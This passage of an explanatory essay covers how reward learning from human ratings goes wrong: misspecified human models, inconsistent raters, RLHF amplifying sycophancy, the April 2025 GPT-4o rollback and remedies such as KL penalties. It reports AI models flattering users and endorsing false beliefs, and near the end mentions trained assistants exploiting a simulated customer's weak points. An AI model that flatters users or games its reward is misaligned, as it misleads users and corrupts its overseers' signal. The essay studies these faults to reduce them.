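In small grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged the physics. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the human model. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they underestimated gravity. As the model was moved step by step from near-perfect play towards a policy that imitated these players, the inferred reward steadily improved. This is somewhat reassuring, but every intermediate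 model lay on a straight path between the two policies, so the test couldn't have revealed the kind of quirk described in the first theorem.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that reward functions with similar parameters can lead to very different behaviour, and that several rewards usually fit the same data equally well. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity holds in ordinary cases. Their own method identifies which kinds of error each human model can have before the inferred reward goes wrong.

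| Model of the person | Tolerance of error |
|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Tolerates many kinds of error: the inferred reward still has the same best policy |
| Maximises reward plus randomness (causal entropy) | Between the two |

These rankings come from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also finds that none of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor (how much less the person values later rewards than earlier ones) or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate conclude that even mild errors of either kind can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

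A small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the value inferred for a delayed reward. Suppose someone is indifferent between a good dinner tonight and a concert in 20 weeks. The concert must be worth 1.2 dinners to her if she discounts by 1% a week, and 2.8 dinners if she discounts by 5%. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these rates gets the concert's value wrong by more than a factor of two.

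This problem seems smaller for chat models because raters who compare finished replies don't have to plan. It still arises when the quality of advice depends on what happens later. A rater who picks the more soothing reply and gives little weight to its effects next month has a different discount factor from the one the developer has in mind.

Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheap ones beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations, such errors usually did no harm, and the median regret was zero. The worst cases arose when the robot wrongly believed that the person could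 choose the best option, and it could then learn the opposite of what she wanted. When a rater compares two replies, the options are known, but a user who gives a thumbs-up to a single reply never saw the franker reply that the model might have given.

### Raters without an opinion

Pollsters have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they hold no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same behaviour in two datasets in which individuals had rated the same or similar material more than once. One was PRISM and the other was PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

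When the same person rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. A PluriHarms rater scored two differently worded requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0.

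Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt and reply were identical. They judged that 57% reflected no opinion, as with the greeting. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind, as with the reply about the role model, which can look balanced or evasive. The sample was small, and the sorting relied on judgement.

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, a systematic difference that would not average out over more raters as random inconsistency would. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale itself, since a rater who scores every alarming prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce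 a better reward model.

### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a chat model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. Raters reward it to some degree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let agreement be 1 for a reply that endorses it and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

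change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

with both quantities taken over the replies of the untrained model. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with very high rewards. If the untrained model nearly always corrects the user, the covariance is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

With a strong penalty, training shifts the model towards whichever kind of reply has the higher average reward, but with a weak penalty a few extreme replies can decide the direction. Suppose the untrained model corrects the user 80% of the time, with a reward of 1 for each correction, and agrees the other 20% of the time. Of the agreeing replies, 90% are plain and have a reward of 0.5, and 10% are gushing and have a reward of 3. Agreeing replies average only 0.75, so honest replies seem to be favoured.

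| β | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 59% |

Light training slightly reduces sycophancy, and heavier training of the same model against the same reward triples it.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward's tilt towards agreement back to the raters. They average, over every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, this average has the same sign as the average reward for agreeing replies minus the average for correcting ones. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten and correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

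Researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, or a follow-up such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward, which optimises for reward without the compute needed for training. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

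The reward predicted the direction of change, which was the main claim. Shapira and colleagues used existing reward models and did not vary the human judgements behind them, so their tests don't establish where the tilt came from. They also note that on most prompts the reward was higher for truthful answers.

They conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt themselves may believe a mistake in it, and will then prefer the reply that repeats it. If so, developers who let users judge the replies to their own prompts should get more sycophantic models than developers who use outside raters. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, but an event at OpenAI the year before is at least consistent with it.

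### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users found the updated model fawning, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

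The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company reported no experiment separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

A worked example of the optimal policy makes this explanation plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while clicks score the flattering one 2 points higher. The frank reply leads by 0.1 overall when clicks get 30% of the weight, but trails by 0.2 when they get 40%. If the policy starts from an even split and β is 0.1, that change in weight cuts the optimal share of frank replies from 73% to 12%. Several harmless-looking changes could produce a shift in weights this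 small.

A thumbs-up records that a reply pleased someone at that moment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI thus treated momentary approval as if it measured users' interests. The users who clicked may also have been unrepresentative, since not everyone clicks, though OpenAI doesn't mention this.

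Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

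The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it judged the update by aggregate clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had itself been trained on clicks. Bastani and colleagues found much the same mistake in management research. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on what users liked in the moment.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and invite some users to try models earlier. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Only this last change targets the reward itself, and it is harder because developers must wait to learn whether users were glad of the advice.

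### Telling disagreement from noise

Some remedies try to model the differences between raters, but ordinary comparison data can't show how their preferences differ. Suppose everyone in one town is nearly indifferent between two answers and picks A 70% of the time, while in another town 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. If each person answers once, both towns produce a 70/30 split, and collecting more data of this kind won't distinguish them.

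Asking each person twice distinguishes the two towns, because 58% of people in the first would give the same answer both times, while everyone in the second would. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that one comparison per rater can't identify the types of rater in a population, but two can under mild conditions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method in a class covering most practical ones can use anonymous data to estimate how much raters' views vary. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate this and to correct DPO approximately. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model recovered the tastes of two opposed raters in a toy problem without knowing who had given which answer, but the same approach failed at a larger scale.

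*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that repeating questions isn't sufficient either, since a forced choice can hide people who have no preference. Raters also need a way to decline. A developer needs both repeats and abstentions to know how much of a 70/30 split reflects lasting disagreement and how much reflects raters with no preference.

Even this would not help with the cake recipe, because the people with allergies pick B every time, whether A lowers their welfare by 5 units or by half a unit. The more reliably raters choose what they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they care. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that the worst-case loss of average welfare grows as raters become more decisive, for Bradley-Terry and for every other rule that uses one comparison per person.

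They describe one rule, Nash learning, that comes close to the best possible in this respect. It doesn't use a reward. It looks for the policy whose replies have the best chance of being preferred by raters to those of its strongest rival. It also works when preferences form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But with only two answers it picks the one the majority prefers, so it would give the short recipe too.

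To learn how strong a preference is, a developer needs other evidence. One could ask raters whether they would accept a recipe three times as long to keep the allergen list. One could also measure how long people take to answer, because people with a strong preference usually choose quickly.

### Adapting to one person

If the assistant knew which users had an allergy, it could give each user the right answer, for an average gain of 0.7 units over always giving B. If it identified both sorts of user correctly 90% of the time, the gain would be 0.48 units, and at about 68% it would do no better than always giving B.

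Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a reward model to infer a new person's tastes from a few of their past choices, without retraining. They prove that, given only the choices, the model can stay wrong about some new people however many examples it sees. Adding response times removes this error in theory, and it substantially improved predictions on both simulated and real decisions.

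The paper presents the first result as a fundamental limit of binary choices, which seems too strong. The proof covers a transformer with a single simplified layer that can only apply a fixed linear map to a summary of the person's choices. Under the paper's assumptions, an ordinary logistic regression on enough varied comparisons from one person would recover that person's reward. A better argument for using response times is probably that a user will make only a limited number of choices, and each one reveals more if the response time is recorded too.

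Personalisation corrects errors about the mix of people, but it can make the third error worse. A user who enjoys agreement will teach the assistant to agree. After the rollback, OpenAI proposed more personalisation, arguing that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, but it also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes increased sycophancy. An assistant adapting to one person would need evidence of both what they liked and what turned out well for them.

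### Optimising less

The simplest protection is a stronger penalty for moving away from the untrained model. The table gives the average value per reply in the recipe example, relative to always giving B. In the last two columns, only 10% of people need the allergen list, so A is the better answer.

| β | A's share, 30% need B | Average value | A's share, 10% need B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
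| Untrained | 50% | −0.40 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 70% | −0.56 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 84% | −0.68 | 99% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | −0.80 | over 99.99% | 0.40 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes the result 0.04 units worse when the reward points the right way and 0.24 units better when it doesn't. At a β of 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' 70 to 30 split exactly. Removing the penalty causes what Raheja and Pochhi's survey calls preference collapse, in which the model always gives the reply with the highest reward and minority preferences vanish. The survey also describes how, under heavy optimisation, the learned reward usually keeps rising while the real quality peaks and then declines. A penalty slows this down but can't correct a reward that points the wrong way, and in the left half of the table every amount of training does harm.

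A developer who can identify the fault can use a narrower limit. Shapira and colleagues derive that the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. In the example with the gushing replies and a β of 0.5, subtracting 0.88 from the reward for every agreeing reply holds agreement at 20%. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when the developer picked the best of several replies.

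A penalty on agreement needs a detector that recognises it, but a reply can endorse a user's belief through what it leaves out. If the detector misses this, training will favour replies that agree by omission, much as assistants trained with a simulated customer learn to exploit its weak points.
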